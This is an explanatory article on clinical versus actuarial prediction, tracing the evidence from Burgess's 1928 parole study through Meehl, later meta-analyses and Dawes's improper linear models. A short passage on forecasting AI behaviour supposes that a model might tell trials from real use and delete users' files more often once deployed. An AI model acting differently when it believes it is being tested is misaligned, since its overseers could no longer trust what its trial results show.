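# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and the broken-leg problem

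## What are clinical and actuarial prediction, and how can they be compared fairly?

Clinical prediction and actuarial prediction are two ways of using information about a case to make a forecast. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information in their head, as when a doctor predicts the course of an illness or an admissions officer predicts how an applicant will do. In actuarial prediction, someone applies a fixed formula or table based on the outcomes of past cases. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. The standard objection to that record is the broken-leg problem. An expert can notice a rare, decisive fact that the formula doesn't include, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular moviegoer at home.

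### Burgess's parole study

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace the earliest comparison they know of to a 1928 report on parole in Illinois. Two years earlier, escaping inmates had murdered a deputy warden, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. According to Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, the governor appointed a commission of experts that included Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago.

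Burgess studied 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons. (Some accounts give a total of 1,000, an error from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl that Grove and Meehl later corrected.) For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favorable, giving each one point regardless of its importance. The factors included the crime, the length of the sentence, age, previous offenses, the father's nationality and a "social type" such as hobo or gangster. The count separated the extremes well. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors offended again, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five.

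Prison psychiatrists had also predicted how the men would do on parole. How accurate they were compared with the count depends on whose figures one uses. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the passage from the 1954 book that gives Meehl's figures.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
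| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's count, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl, who mention three psychiatrists, write that they were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In Recht's figures, the count was a point ahead of the better psychiatrist on success and level with the better one on failure. The choice of cutoff, the score below which the count predicts failure, may explain the difference between the two accounts. Recht's figures use a cutoff of ten favorable factors. With a lower cutoff, only the men with the lowest scores are predicted to fail, so a larger share of those predictions are correct. But some men with fairly low scores are then predicted to succeed, so a smaller share of the success predictions are correct. Meehl's figures differ from Recht's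 in this direction.

A bigger problem with the table is that the psychiatrists' percentages leave out the men they marked "doubtful", while the count covered everybody. Burgess does not report how many men were left out.

### What the terms mean

A prediction is clinical when a person combines the evidence informally, sometimes after talking with colleagues, and could not write the process down as a procedure for someone else to repeat. The term also covers predictions made outside clinics. The judges in the studies that Grove and Meehl collected included psychologists and social workers, but also members of parole boards and admissions committees.

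Mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same data. A clerk with a pencil can do it, and it need not involve statistics. In Recht's example, an official decides eligibility for a tax credit by comparing income and expenses with a threshold, without needing to consult the history of earlier taxpayers. Actuarial prediction, also called statistical prediction, is mechanical prediction whose procedure is based on observed relations between data and outcomes. Adding up the scores in Burgess's study is mechanical. It becomes actuarial when someone looks up how often men with a given score broke parole and applies that frequency to the next man with the same score. Those earlier men are his reference class, the group of past cases used to predict his outcome.

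Writers in this field often call all mechanical methods "actuarial." This loose usage causes few problems in most of the older studies, but a formula whose weights an expert made up is mechanical without being actuarial.

### The data and the way of combining them

Meehl carefully distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining them. A psychologist can enter a test score into a formula or weigh it by judgment, and can do the same with an impression from an interview. This gives four pairings of data and method, and it is easy to confuse a dispute about one with a dispute about another.

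Theodore Sarbin's study of freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939 includes an example of hard data combined mechanically. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation and read off a predicted grade average. A psychologist who makes a diagnosis from the printed profile of a personality questionnaire uses equally hard data but combines them mentally.

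A study of case records that Meehl described compares the two ways of combining impressions. Skilled readers went through notes of clients' first interviews and rated several fairly complex features of each case. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted a measure of the client's progress with a correlation of .52 in 47 new cases. The same readers also made their own overall predictions from the same notes, but these had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. The readers evidently picked up useful information from the interviews but lost it when they combined it themselves.

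Formulas can therefore use expert perception as an input, and often do. Burgess, for example, tabulated the personality type that a psychiatric examination had assigned to each prisoner. Meehl wanted to compare ways of getting from a given set of facts and impressions to a forecast, rather than to compare numbers with human insight.

### Measuring accuracy

If 25 of 100 parolees will violate parole, the base rate, or frequency of the outcome in the whole group, is 25 percent. Someone who predicts success for all 100 will be right 75 times, a hit rate of 75 percent, without identifying any violators. Now suppose that a rule flags 20 of the parolees as likely violators and that 12 of them violate. The other 13 violators are among the 80 parolees predicted to succeed, so 67 of those 80 predictions are right. The rule's hit rate is 12 plus 67 out of 100, or 79 percent.

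The rule's hit rate is barely better than the blanket forecast's. The difference is clearer in their validity, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they line up perfectly. The rule's validity is about .40, while the blanket forecast's is undefined because its predictions never vary.

The percentages in Burgess's study instead give the share of correct forecasts separately for men predicted to fail (in the invented example, 12 of 20, or 60 percent) and men predicted to succeed (67 of 80, or 84 percent). These percentages depend on the base rate as well as the forecaster's skill. In a prison where half the men break parole, any forecaster's predictions of success will come true less often.

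Grove and Meehl had to put studies with different measures on one scale, where an increase in hit rate from 50 to 60 percent roughly equals an increase in validity from .50 to .57.

Sarbin's results show that the same correlations can lead to different conclusions. For the 73 male students, the equation's predictions correlated .45 with outcomes and those of the university's counselors .35. For female students, the correlations were .70 and .69. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, so among the men the equation accounted for about 20 percent and the counselors for about 12. Grove and Meehl call this 8-point difference significant, but in 1954 Meehl had looked at the same correlations and reported no significant difference between the methods.

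### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both methods have to predict the same cases, including the hard ones. If a psychiatrist gives a verdict on only 60 of the 100 parolees and gets 51 right, the psychiatrist's accuracy is 85 percent, well above the rule's 79. But if the psychiatrist would have done no better than a coin toss on the other 40, accuracy across all 100 would be 71 percent, below the rule's. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict some cases while the formula had to predict them all. If clinicians could answer "maybe" and this clearly meant a middling degree of confidence, they kept the study, scored the answers 1, 2 and 3, and correlated the scores with the outcomes.

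The formula must also have no more information than the clinician. Grove and Meehl accepted a study if both sides had the same data or if one side's data were a subset of the other's. They rejected it if each side had data that the other lacked. In most of the 136 studies they collected, the clinician had all of the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more. Sarbin's counselors, for example, had the clerk's two numbers plus an interviewer's notes, an inventory of vocational interests, a personality inventory, further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview of their own. The extra data favor the clinician, so they may explain why a clinician wins but cannot explain a tie or a loss.

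A formula also needs cross-validation, which means testing it on cases that were not used to build it. If researchers choose weights to fit 50 patients, the weights will partly fit the quirks of those 50, and the formula will do worse on the next 50. In the study of interview notes, the formula's correlation was .62 in the cases used to build it and .52 in new ones. Sarbin's equation meets this requirement because it came from an earlier group of students.

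It is less clear whether Burgess's count had this problem. Grove and Meehl consider the problem negligible because the sample was large, the list of factors was fixed in advance and Burgess did not try to find the best weights. They also write that expert opinion decided which factors were favorable. According to another description, a man earned a point for belonging to any category whose violation rate was below the average for all parolees. If so, the outcomes of these same men helped to set the scores. With 3,000 cases and equal weights the advantage was probably small, though Meehl called what Burgess had done "postdiction".

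Meehl knew that several of the other early studies had tested an equation only on the group used to set its weights, which makes the equation look more accurate than it is. But he pointed out that eight of the fifteen studies with several variables had put the equation at a disadvantage by using weights assigned by judgment or another method short of the best. The two biases don't cancel exactly, so a reader of the early literature has to look at the studies one at a time.

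Whoever judges the outcome should not be influenced by the forecast. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, the psychiatric staff predicted how patients would respond, and the patients' actual responses were later judged at a staff meeting. Grove and Meehl suspect that the predictions biased these judgments in the psychiatrists' favor.

The choice of expert also affects whether a comparison is fair. Meehl complained that the clinician in these studies was "a shadowy figure" of whose skill readers learned little. Some critics wanted to compare the formula with only the best clinician, but choosing that clinician after seeing the results has the same flaw as testing a formula without cross-validation. In a 1936 comparison at Harvard, three members of the freshman dean's office and an equation each predicted the grades of 100 students. The equation came second of the four,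 but the gap between it and the top forecaster was too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. Showing that the top forecaster was skilled rather than lucky would have required following all three people for another year.

### Meehl's question

*A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005) records that Paul Meehl (1920–2003) spent his career at the University of Minnesota, where he became Regents Professor, and was president of the American Psychological Association in 1962. He came to psychology through Freud, then trained under behaviorists who had no patience with Freud. This conflict contributed to a series of lectures in 1947, which grew into *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He struggled to find a publisher for the book, which appeared in 1954.

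Researchers disagreed at the time about whether the frequency of an outcome in a group had any bearing on an individual member. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that it did not. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80 percent chance of doing so; he is certain to offend or certain not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued against this view in 1952: if every patient is unique, then a doctor's memory of earlier patients is worthless too. Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique but sided more with Hill. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work on the subject, concludes that nobody has significantly improved on his defense of applying group frequencies to individuals.

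Meehl asked whether clinical or actuarial prediction is more accurate when both use the same data about a person and the possible outcomes are few and listed in advance. All but one of the 16 to 20 studies he could find concerned whether an applicant would pass a course, a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would recover. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, where no one has listed the possible answers. He also asked for more research to establish in which classes of situations each method does better.

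People now also need to forecast how AI systems will behave. To find out whether a model will delete files that its user meant to keep, a developer can run it on 10,000 trial tasks and count the failures. Three failures would suggest that failure is very rare. An engineer who knows how the model was trained, or who has examined its internal workings, may still expect frequent failures in real use, perhaps because the model can distinguish trials from real use. Another engineer might expect fewer failures than the trials showed, because the three came from a fault that is now gone.

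In Meehl's terms, the count is actuarial and the engineers' forecasts are clinical, however technical the data, because the engineers combine the data in their heads. A fair comparison would use both methods to forecast the same situations before anyone knew the results. This is easy to arrange for more trial tasks of the same kind, but much harder for the situations where the two methods disagree most, because the trial tasks don't resemble them.

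## How often do statistical rules predict better than experts?

In the largest collection of comparisons, statistical rules were clearly more accurate than experts in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were close. The figures are ranges because they depend on the method of analysis. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reports them for the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had described four years earlier. Those studies also vary a great deal in the size of the gap, the information each side had and the quality of the outcome data.

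### Four comparisons

In Sarbin's study of Minnesota freshmen, the equation predicted better than the counselors for the men (.45 against .35) and about as well for the women. With only 73 men, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the study is weak evidence that the equation was better. It is stronger evidence that the counselors' extra test scores and interviews did little to improve their accuracy.

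Phyllis Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia had a much wider gap. Wittman built a 30-item scale, which raters scored from each patient's social history and psychiatric examination. The items ranged from nearly plain facts, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, to highly interpretive judgments, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on how often earlier studies had mentioned each item and how important earlier researchers had considered it. The psychiatric staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. Grove and Meehl give the share of correct forecasts for each outcome, which they read off a graph in Wittman's paper. The bottom row is the average over all the patients.

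| Outcome of treatment | Scale correct | Psychiatrists correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 90% | 52% | 56 |
| Much improved | 86% | 41% | 66 |
| Improved | 75% | 36% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 46% | 34% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 85% | 49% | 139 |
| All patients | 81% | 45% | 343 |

Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41 percent of the time. The psychiatrists barely did better, even though some of them probably helped to judge the outcomes they had predicted. But Wittman's result is not typical, because a lead of 36 percentage points is far larger than the average in later reviews.

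In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a comparison of human judges and a simple rule that used the same data. The data were the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire scored on a set of scales. The task was to tell from a patient's scores alone whether the diagnosis was psychosis or neurosis. The 29 judges, who included novices and experts, were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the best judge was right 67 percent of the time. Goldberg's rule, which adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and classifies the patient as psychotic if the result is high enough, was right 70 percent of the time.

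None of the judges met the patients, so the result applies to reading profiles rather than diagnosis in a clinic. The rule may also have had a small advantage. Goldberg tried an extremely large number of formulas, as Grove and Meehl point out, and this one became famous because it did so well. It is probably fairer to compare the rule with the best judge than with the average one, which reduces the gap from eight points to three.

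Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, separated what experts saw from how they combined it. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients and rated nine features of the tissue, then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the nine features did. The pathologists evidently saw something relevant on the slides but did not carry it into their overall ratings, much like the readers of interview notes in the study that Meehl described. However, the pathologists may not have meant their severity ratings as forecasts of survival time.

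### Wins, ties and losses

In his 1954 book, Meehl scored a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher as a win for the clinicians. The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1955 that the study's test statistics were too high, and Grove and Meehl say that it should have counted as a tie. In Meehl's 1957 count of 27 studies, 17 favored the formula, 10 were about equal, and none favored the clinician.

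Grove and Meehl's own count was much larger. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared the two methods for predicting human behavior or health. The 136 studies they accepted contained 617 comparisons, because many researchers had tried several formulas or several groups of judges. They took the median difference within each study as its result, so that a study with dozens of comparisons would not dominate.

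They set the threshold for counting one method as better at 0.1 on their common scale, which is about the difference between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent. By this standard, the rule did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two tied in 64.

Grove and Meehl admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and some respectable leads count as ties under it. Goldberg's result, 70 percent against 62, comes to about 0.085 on their scale, just short of a win. Sarbin's comes to 0.12 for the men and 0.02 for the women. If a reviewer used only those two comparisons from the study, the median would be 0.07 and the study would count as a tie. So in the 64 studies counted as ties, neither experts nor rules were far ahead, but they weren't necessarily equally accurate.

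Grove and Meehl also argue that it is fair to count ties in the rule's favor, because a rule usually costs less than an expert's time. Lower cost is a good reason to use the rule, but it is not evidence about which method is more accurate.

The split of 64, 64 and 8 is the best-known result in this literature and also the most favorable to the rules. By that count, rules predicted clearly better than experts in 47 percent of the 136 studies and clearly worse in 6 percent. The 2000 paper gives a range for each share, and at the ends least favorable to rules, they did clearly better in a third of the studies and clearly worse in about one in six. Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical prediction over all the studies at about 10 percent.

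Chance cannot explain the overall direction of the results. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a split as lopsided as 64 to 8 among the 72 studies with a clear winner would be less than one in a billion.

The eight studies in which clinicians predicted better are harder to interpret. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which experts could usefully specialize, and they describe the result as disappointing. The eight studies did not come mainly from one field or profession and had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl think the most likely explanation is luck combined with the clinicians' extra information. That may well be right, but eight studies are too few for a convincing search for a common feature. If experts had a real advantage in one narrow kind of task, it might have produced only one or two of the eight results, and nobody could have told those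 from flukes. Repeating each study with new cases would be a better test.

The reviewers found that neither experience nor years of professional training made any real difference to how well clinicians did against the rules. Clinicians did worse relative to the rules when the data included a clinical interview. Among the rules, formulas with carefully chosen weights did best, and simple sums of raw scores did less well. Formulas in which one variable changes the effect of another seemed to do better than plain weighted sums, but this was almost entirely due to Goldberg's study. Without it, the difference in hit rate was about two percentage points.

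In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published another meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of separate studies, covering only predictions by mental health practitioners. It included 67 studies from 56 years of research. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the most stringent set of studies. Their advantage was smaller when clinicians knew the base rate of the outcome. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and asked both sides of the debate for more temperance. Their numbers are close to those of Grove and colleagues, and the two groups differ mainly in how impressive they consider an advantage of that size.

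### Hiring and admissions

The advantage is larger in hiring. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants, employees and students. In each, researchers had compared a formula with expert judgment in predicting the same outcome from much the same information. The experts were familiar with the jobs and organizations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and each outcome.

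| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| College grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

By Grove and Meehl's threshold, the formulas predict job performance, training and grades better than the experts do, and the two methods tie on the other two outcomes. For job performance, the correlation between prediction and outcome is more than one and a half times as high for the formulas as for the experts.

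The figures for the formulas are somewhat high because they assume that an organization has refined its weights on very many applicants. Kuncel and colleagues also estimated how well a formula fitted to one sample would predict outcomes in the next. By that measure, the formulas no longer did better than the experts on two of the five outcomes, though they did not do worse.

Some of the averages also come from very little data. Only two samples measured performance in training. The near tie on other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree or passing comprehensive exams, depends largely on a 1964 study of 38 students. In that study, faculty ratings correlated .74 with the outcome and the formula .54. Without this study, the experts' average would fall from .46 to about .38. Another sample compares a formula's accuracy for 111 students with an admissions committee's for 23, so it does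 not fully meet the requirement that both methods predict the same cases.

### Modest accuracy on both sides

Being better than an expert does not make a rule accurate. A correlation of .44 with job performance accounts for about 19 percent of the variation between workers, compared with 8 percent for the experts' .28. Most of what makes one worker better than another is missing from both forecasts. (The true figures are probably somewhat higher. Employers can only observe the people they hire, who differ less from one another than applicants do, and supervisors' ratings of performance are themselves unreliable.)

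Forecasts of behavior after prison can be much less accurate. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes research on parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers' judgments had a correlation of at most .06 with what happened later. A model with three variables reached .22. That is more than three times as high, but the model still accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes. A parole board that switched to the model would make somewhat better decisions but would still often be wrong about individual prisoners.

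In Goldberg's study, too, the rule misclassified three patients in ten. Such error rates leave plenty of mistakes for a forecaster with new and relevant information to correct. But the information that experts had in these studies, including interviews, seldom helped them do so.

### The quality of the evidence

Critics have most often attacked the quality of the studies on crime. In 2021, Viljoen and colleagues published an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews) on predicting violence and other offending. Of the nine reviews they found, six drew a conclusion about structured methods, such as formulas and scored checklists, and all six found that these methods predicted better than unaided judgment. But when Viljoen and colleagues went back to 46 original studies of unaided judgment behind these reviews, they rated 41 (89 percent) as having a high risk of bias. Almost two-thirds of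 the 46 dated from the 1980s or earlier.

Only 15 of the 46 studies recorded an explicit judgment of risk. In another 19, researchers inferred the judgment from a legal decision, assuming, for example, that anyone recommended for release had seemed low in risk. Judges also consider how much punishment a defendant deserves and whether the jail has room, so their decisions are a poor guide to their predictions. The other 12 studies used substitutes such as a general prognosis.

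Direct comparisons were also rare. Twelve studies tested unaided judgment against a risk assessment tool on the same people, and nine tested it against a formula built for research. The other 25 contained no rule. Comparing their results with those of a tool in another study may mean comparing different kinds of offenders, or a follow-up of a week with one of several years.

In 84 percent of the studies, the experts were professionals at work, and their forecasts usually had consequences. A psychiatrist who expects a patient to become violent may arrange treatment that prevents the violence, and the forecast is then counted as an error. Researchers always scored the tools only for research, so those scores did not affect the outcomes.

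Finally, many of the formulas had not been properly tested. In nine of ten studies that compared experts with a research formula, the researchers typically had not tried the formula on a new sample. A 1994 review by Douglas Mossman shows how much this can matter. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who offends again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would give .50. The formulas averaged .89 in the samples used to build them and .71 in others.

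The lack of direct comparisons could mislead in either direction, but the other flaws tend to favor the rules. They are therefore more worrying than the experts' extra information in Grove and Meehl's collection, which made it harder for the rules to win. But the 89 percent applies only to research on offending, not to studies of grades or job performance, and Goldberg's judges, for instance, gave explicit answers about the same profiles as the rule.

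Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, conducted a preregistered meta-analysis of studies that directly compared a risk assessment tool with unstructured judgment. They found 31 such studies, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments. The tools' total scores predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgment did. This advantage remained when the researchers took each study's risk of bias into account, and it held across different populations, settings and measures of reoffending.

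This answers the complaint about indirect comparisons well, and it makes it unlikely that the weakest studies alone produced the tools' lead. It answers the other complaints less completely, because adjusting for bias works by comparing weaker studies with stronger ones and so cannot correct a flaw that nearly all of them share. If professionals in most of the 31 studies acted on their forecasts, while researchers recorded the tools' scores without acting on them, the experts would still look less accurate than they were.

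With this many judgments, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The legal scholar Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that the average advantage of actuarial methods was "not drastic" and that most of the evidence came from unrelated fields such as medical diagnosis and business failure. The 2025 meta-analysis deals with her second point, since all of its evidence is about offending. But actuarial methods could lead consistently across many studies and still have only a modest advantage.

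The result can depend heavily on how a study is set up. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online with no training in the subject, gave them short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would offend again. According to the 2021 review by Viljoen and colleagues, these participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. However, they learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, which psychiatrists and judges rarely do. When Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 without this feedback, the tools were significantly more accurate than the participants.

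### The tasks behind the record

Grove and Meehl's 136 studies cover a wide range of subjects. Some are medical or psychiatric and concern diagnosis, the course of an illness or the effects of treatment. Others predict success in a job or training program, adjustment to the army or prison, violence, or parole violations. A few predict what will happen to groups of people rather than individuals, such as which firms will go bankrupt. The accuracy of rules in such different areas is one of the strongest points in their favor, because it is hard to think of a flaw in, say, parole records that would also affect college grades.

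Even within this range, statistical rules do not always predict better than experts. Doctors can use short diagnostic rules to decide whether a patient with certain symptoms probably has a particular disease, but in the few direct comparisons so far, these rules have rarely been better than the doctors' own judgment. The rules and the doctors differ mostly in how likely the disease must be before a patient is counted as possibly ill. A more cautious rule misses fewer cases but sends more healthy people for tests, so whether it is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is.

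In other ways the tasks are very similar. Nearly all of them concern recorded outcomes that recur across many people, such as a grade, an arrest or a discharge from hospital. Grove and Meehl searched only for predictions about health and human behavior, so their collection excludes predictions about machines. The method of comparison narrows the range further, because a researcher ordinarily needs past cases to build a statistical rule and then similar cases on which to compare it with the experts. Researchers can't run this kind of test on an event that has happened only once, or on the first patients to receive an entirely new treatment.

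Defenders of expert judgment sometimes argue that it is most useful when circumstances change and an old formula no longer fits. Kuncel and colleagues reply that no study in their field has shown this. They write that jobs have been quite stable, and that descriptions of managers' work from the early 1950s look much like those from the 1990s. They also say a formula still works reasonably well when the importance of its variables shifts, unless a variable that used to predict success starts to predict failure, which they say nobody has observed. This reply is convincing for most hiring, but if jobs have hardly changed, employers have had few chances to learn whether experts or formulas predict better when jobs change.

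## Why do simple rules predict better than experts?

Simple rules predict better than experts partly because experts are inconsistent and often make two different forecasts when they see the same case twice. Experts also tend to give the wrong weights to cues, the separate pieces of evidence about a case, and many seldom learn how their forecasts turned out. A rule treats the same data the same way every time, and it can work well even if its weights are quite rough.

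### Models that beat the judges they copied

Some of the best evidence of inconsistency comes from *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), which reanalyzed the ratings of the 29 judges who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using MMPI scores. Goldberg modeled each judge with an equation, weighting the 11 scores to best reproduce that judge's own ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to set the weights, so the equation contained no information about psychosis beyond what was reflected in the judge's ratings.

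Even so, 25 of the 29 models had higher validity than the judges they copied. The gains were small. Average validity was .31 for the models and .28 for the judges, and the largest gain over any judge was .07. But no judge beat the model by more than about .01. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better in 72 percent of the comparisons.

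Goldberg's explanation is that a judge "has his days." Fatigue, boredom and distractions push individual ratings up or down for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient, and this random error can only lower the judge's accuracy. The model keeps the judge's usual way of weighing the scores and removes the error. It also loses any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a telling combination of two scores. The model therefore predicts better than the judge if the random errors lowered the judge's accuracy more than that insight raised it.

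Goldberg also averaged all 29 judges' ratings of each patient, which cancels most of the random error. The averaged ratings were more valid than the typical judge's, at .35, but a model of them did no better, at .33. Both results are what we would expect if the models of individual judges helped mainly by removing random error. However, Goldberg's simple formula, which added three scores and subtracted two others, reached .44, so removing random error closed less than half of the gap between the typical judge and the formula.

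Dawes knew of one published exception when he wrote *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74 percent of the time and their models 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their models. Goldberg then noted that many of the ratios had lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the models beat their officers. Because rescaling reversed the result, the study is weak support for either side.

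### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model, which developed from the work of Egon Brunswik, to separate the reasons for a judge's errors. They fit two weighted sums to the same cues. One predicts the outcomes as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's forecasts. The lens model equation then breaks down the judge's validity, r:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

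- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from these cues. (The "e" stands for environment.)
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the weighted sum that best predicts those forecasts. It measures how steadily the judge follows a fixed set of weights. (The "s" stands for subject.)
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge's weights lead to the same predictions as the best weights, apart from scale.
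- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums fail to explain. It is positive if the judge tends to be right when departing from the usual weights, perhaps because of a pattern in the cues or a fact that isn't among them.

Replacing the judge with the model makes Rs equal to 1, because the model always applies the same weights. The second term of the equation then becomes zero, and the model's validity is G × Re.

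Suppose a parole interviewer weighs the evidence well (G = 0.9) but is rather inconsistent (Rs = 0.7) and has no valid knowledge beyond the weighted cues (C = 0). Suppose also that the outcomes are moderately predictable (Re = 0.6). The interviewer's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A model that applied the interviewer's own weights consistently would have a validity of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and a formula with the best weights would reach 0.60, so most of the interviewer's disadvantage comes from inconsistency.

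To match the model, the interviewer would need to gain 0.16 from the second half of the equation. The two square roots, 0.80 and 0.71, multiply to 0.57, so C would have to be 0.16 divided by 0.57, or about 0.3. That means the interviewer's departures from the usual weights would have to correlate about 0.3 with the part of the outcomes that the best formula can't explain.

In practice C is usually much lower. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged the results of five decades of lens model research, covering 259 prediction tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The averages were .05 for C, .81 for G, .79 for Re and .80 for Rs. The judges' average validity was .55, and models of them would have averaged .64.

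C averaged .13 in tasks where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and .03 where the experimenters supplied the cues' values. Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges in the first kind of task were using information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. Dawes and colleagues wrote in 1993 that the part of judgment outside the weighted sum is unrelated to accuracy. That is slightly too strong, but an average C of .13 is well below what the interviewer in the example would need.

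The C a judge needs to beat the model also depends on how good the model is. Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one group of 181 the judges clearly beat their models, .20 to .13. Their C in that group was .19, the highest of the seven, but their weights were also very poor (G = .24), so the models were easy to beat.

A consistent judge can still have a low Rs if they follow a complicated pattern, because a weighted sum would reproduce their forecasts badly. But if the pattern were valid, C would be high. The low average for C suggests that most of what the weighted sums miss in people's judgments is either random error or patterns that don't improve the forecasts.

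### Poor weights, and why rough ones are enough

In Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, poor weighting seems to reduce judges' accuracy even more than inconsistency does. Replacing the judges with models of themselves would raise the average validity from .55 to .64, and then using the best weights would raise it to .79. The second gain is probably smaller in practice, because researchers often calculate the best weights from the same cases they use to measure accuracy. Judges weighed the cues fairly well when there were only two or three (an average G of .88) and less well when there were more (.71).

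Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, a committee has to choose between two applicants to graduate school. One scored 750 on the entrance exam and has a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. To weigh 70 exam points against 0.4 grade points, the committee would have to know how much applicants differ on each measure and how well each predicts success, and few people who make these decisions know either.

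A model that uses an expert's own weights predicts well, which is puzzling if experts weigh cues badly. Dawes wrote in 1971 that such a model extracts the valid principles that the expert follows imperfectly. He then asked a research assistant to test random weights. The assistant put all the cues on the same scale and set each one so that a higher value pointed toward the outcome. A computer then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. Dawes reported the results in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) and withdrew his earlier explanation.

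Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the fuller analysis in 1974. The table gives the validity of each method in their five comparisons. The last column is for a formula whose weights came from the outcomes of other cases.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
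| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the models' weights, and equal weights did better than both in every comparison. The judges' own weights therefore added little or nothing. The accuracy came from choosing relevant cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, which people had done before the computer drew any weights.

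The five comparisons are not fully independent, because the two sets of judges in the second and third rows predicted the grades of the same 90 students. The .19 in the fourth row comes from only 23 of the 111 students in that study. But the result does not depend on any one row, and it is compatible with Goldberg's explanation. A formula with random weights is just as consistent as a model of a judge, so consistency can explain why both usually beat the judges.

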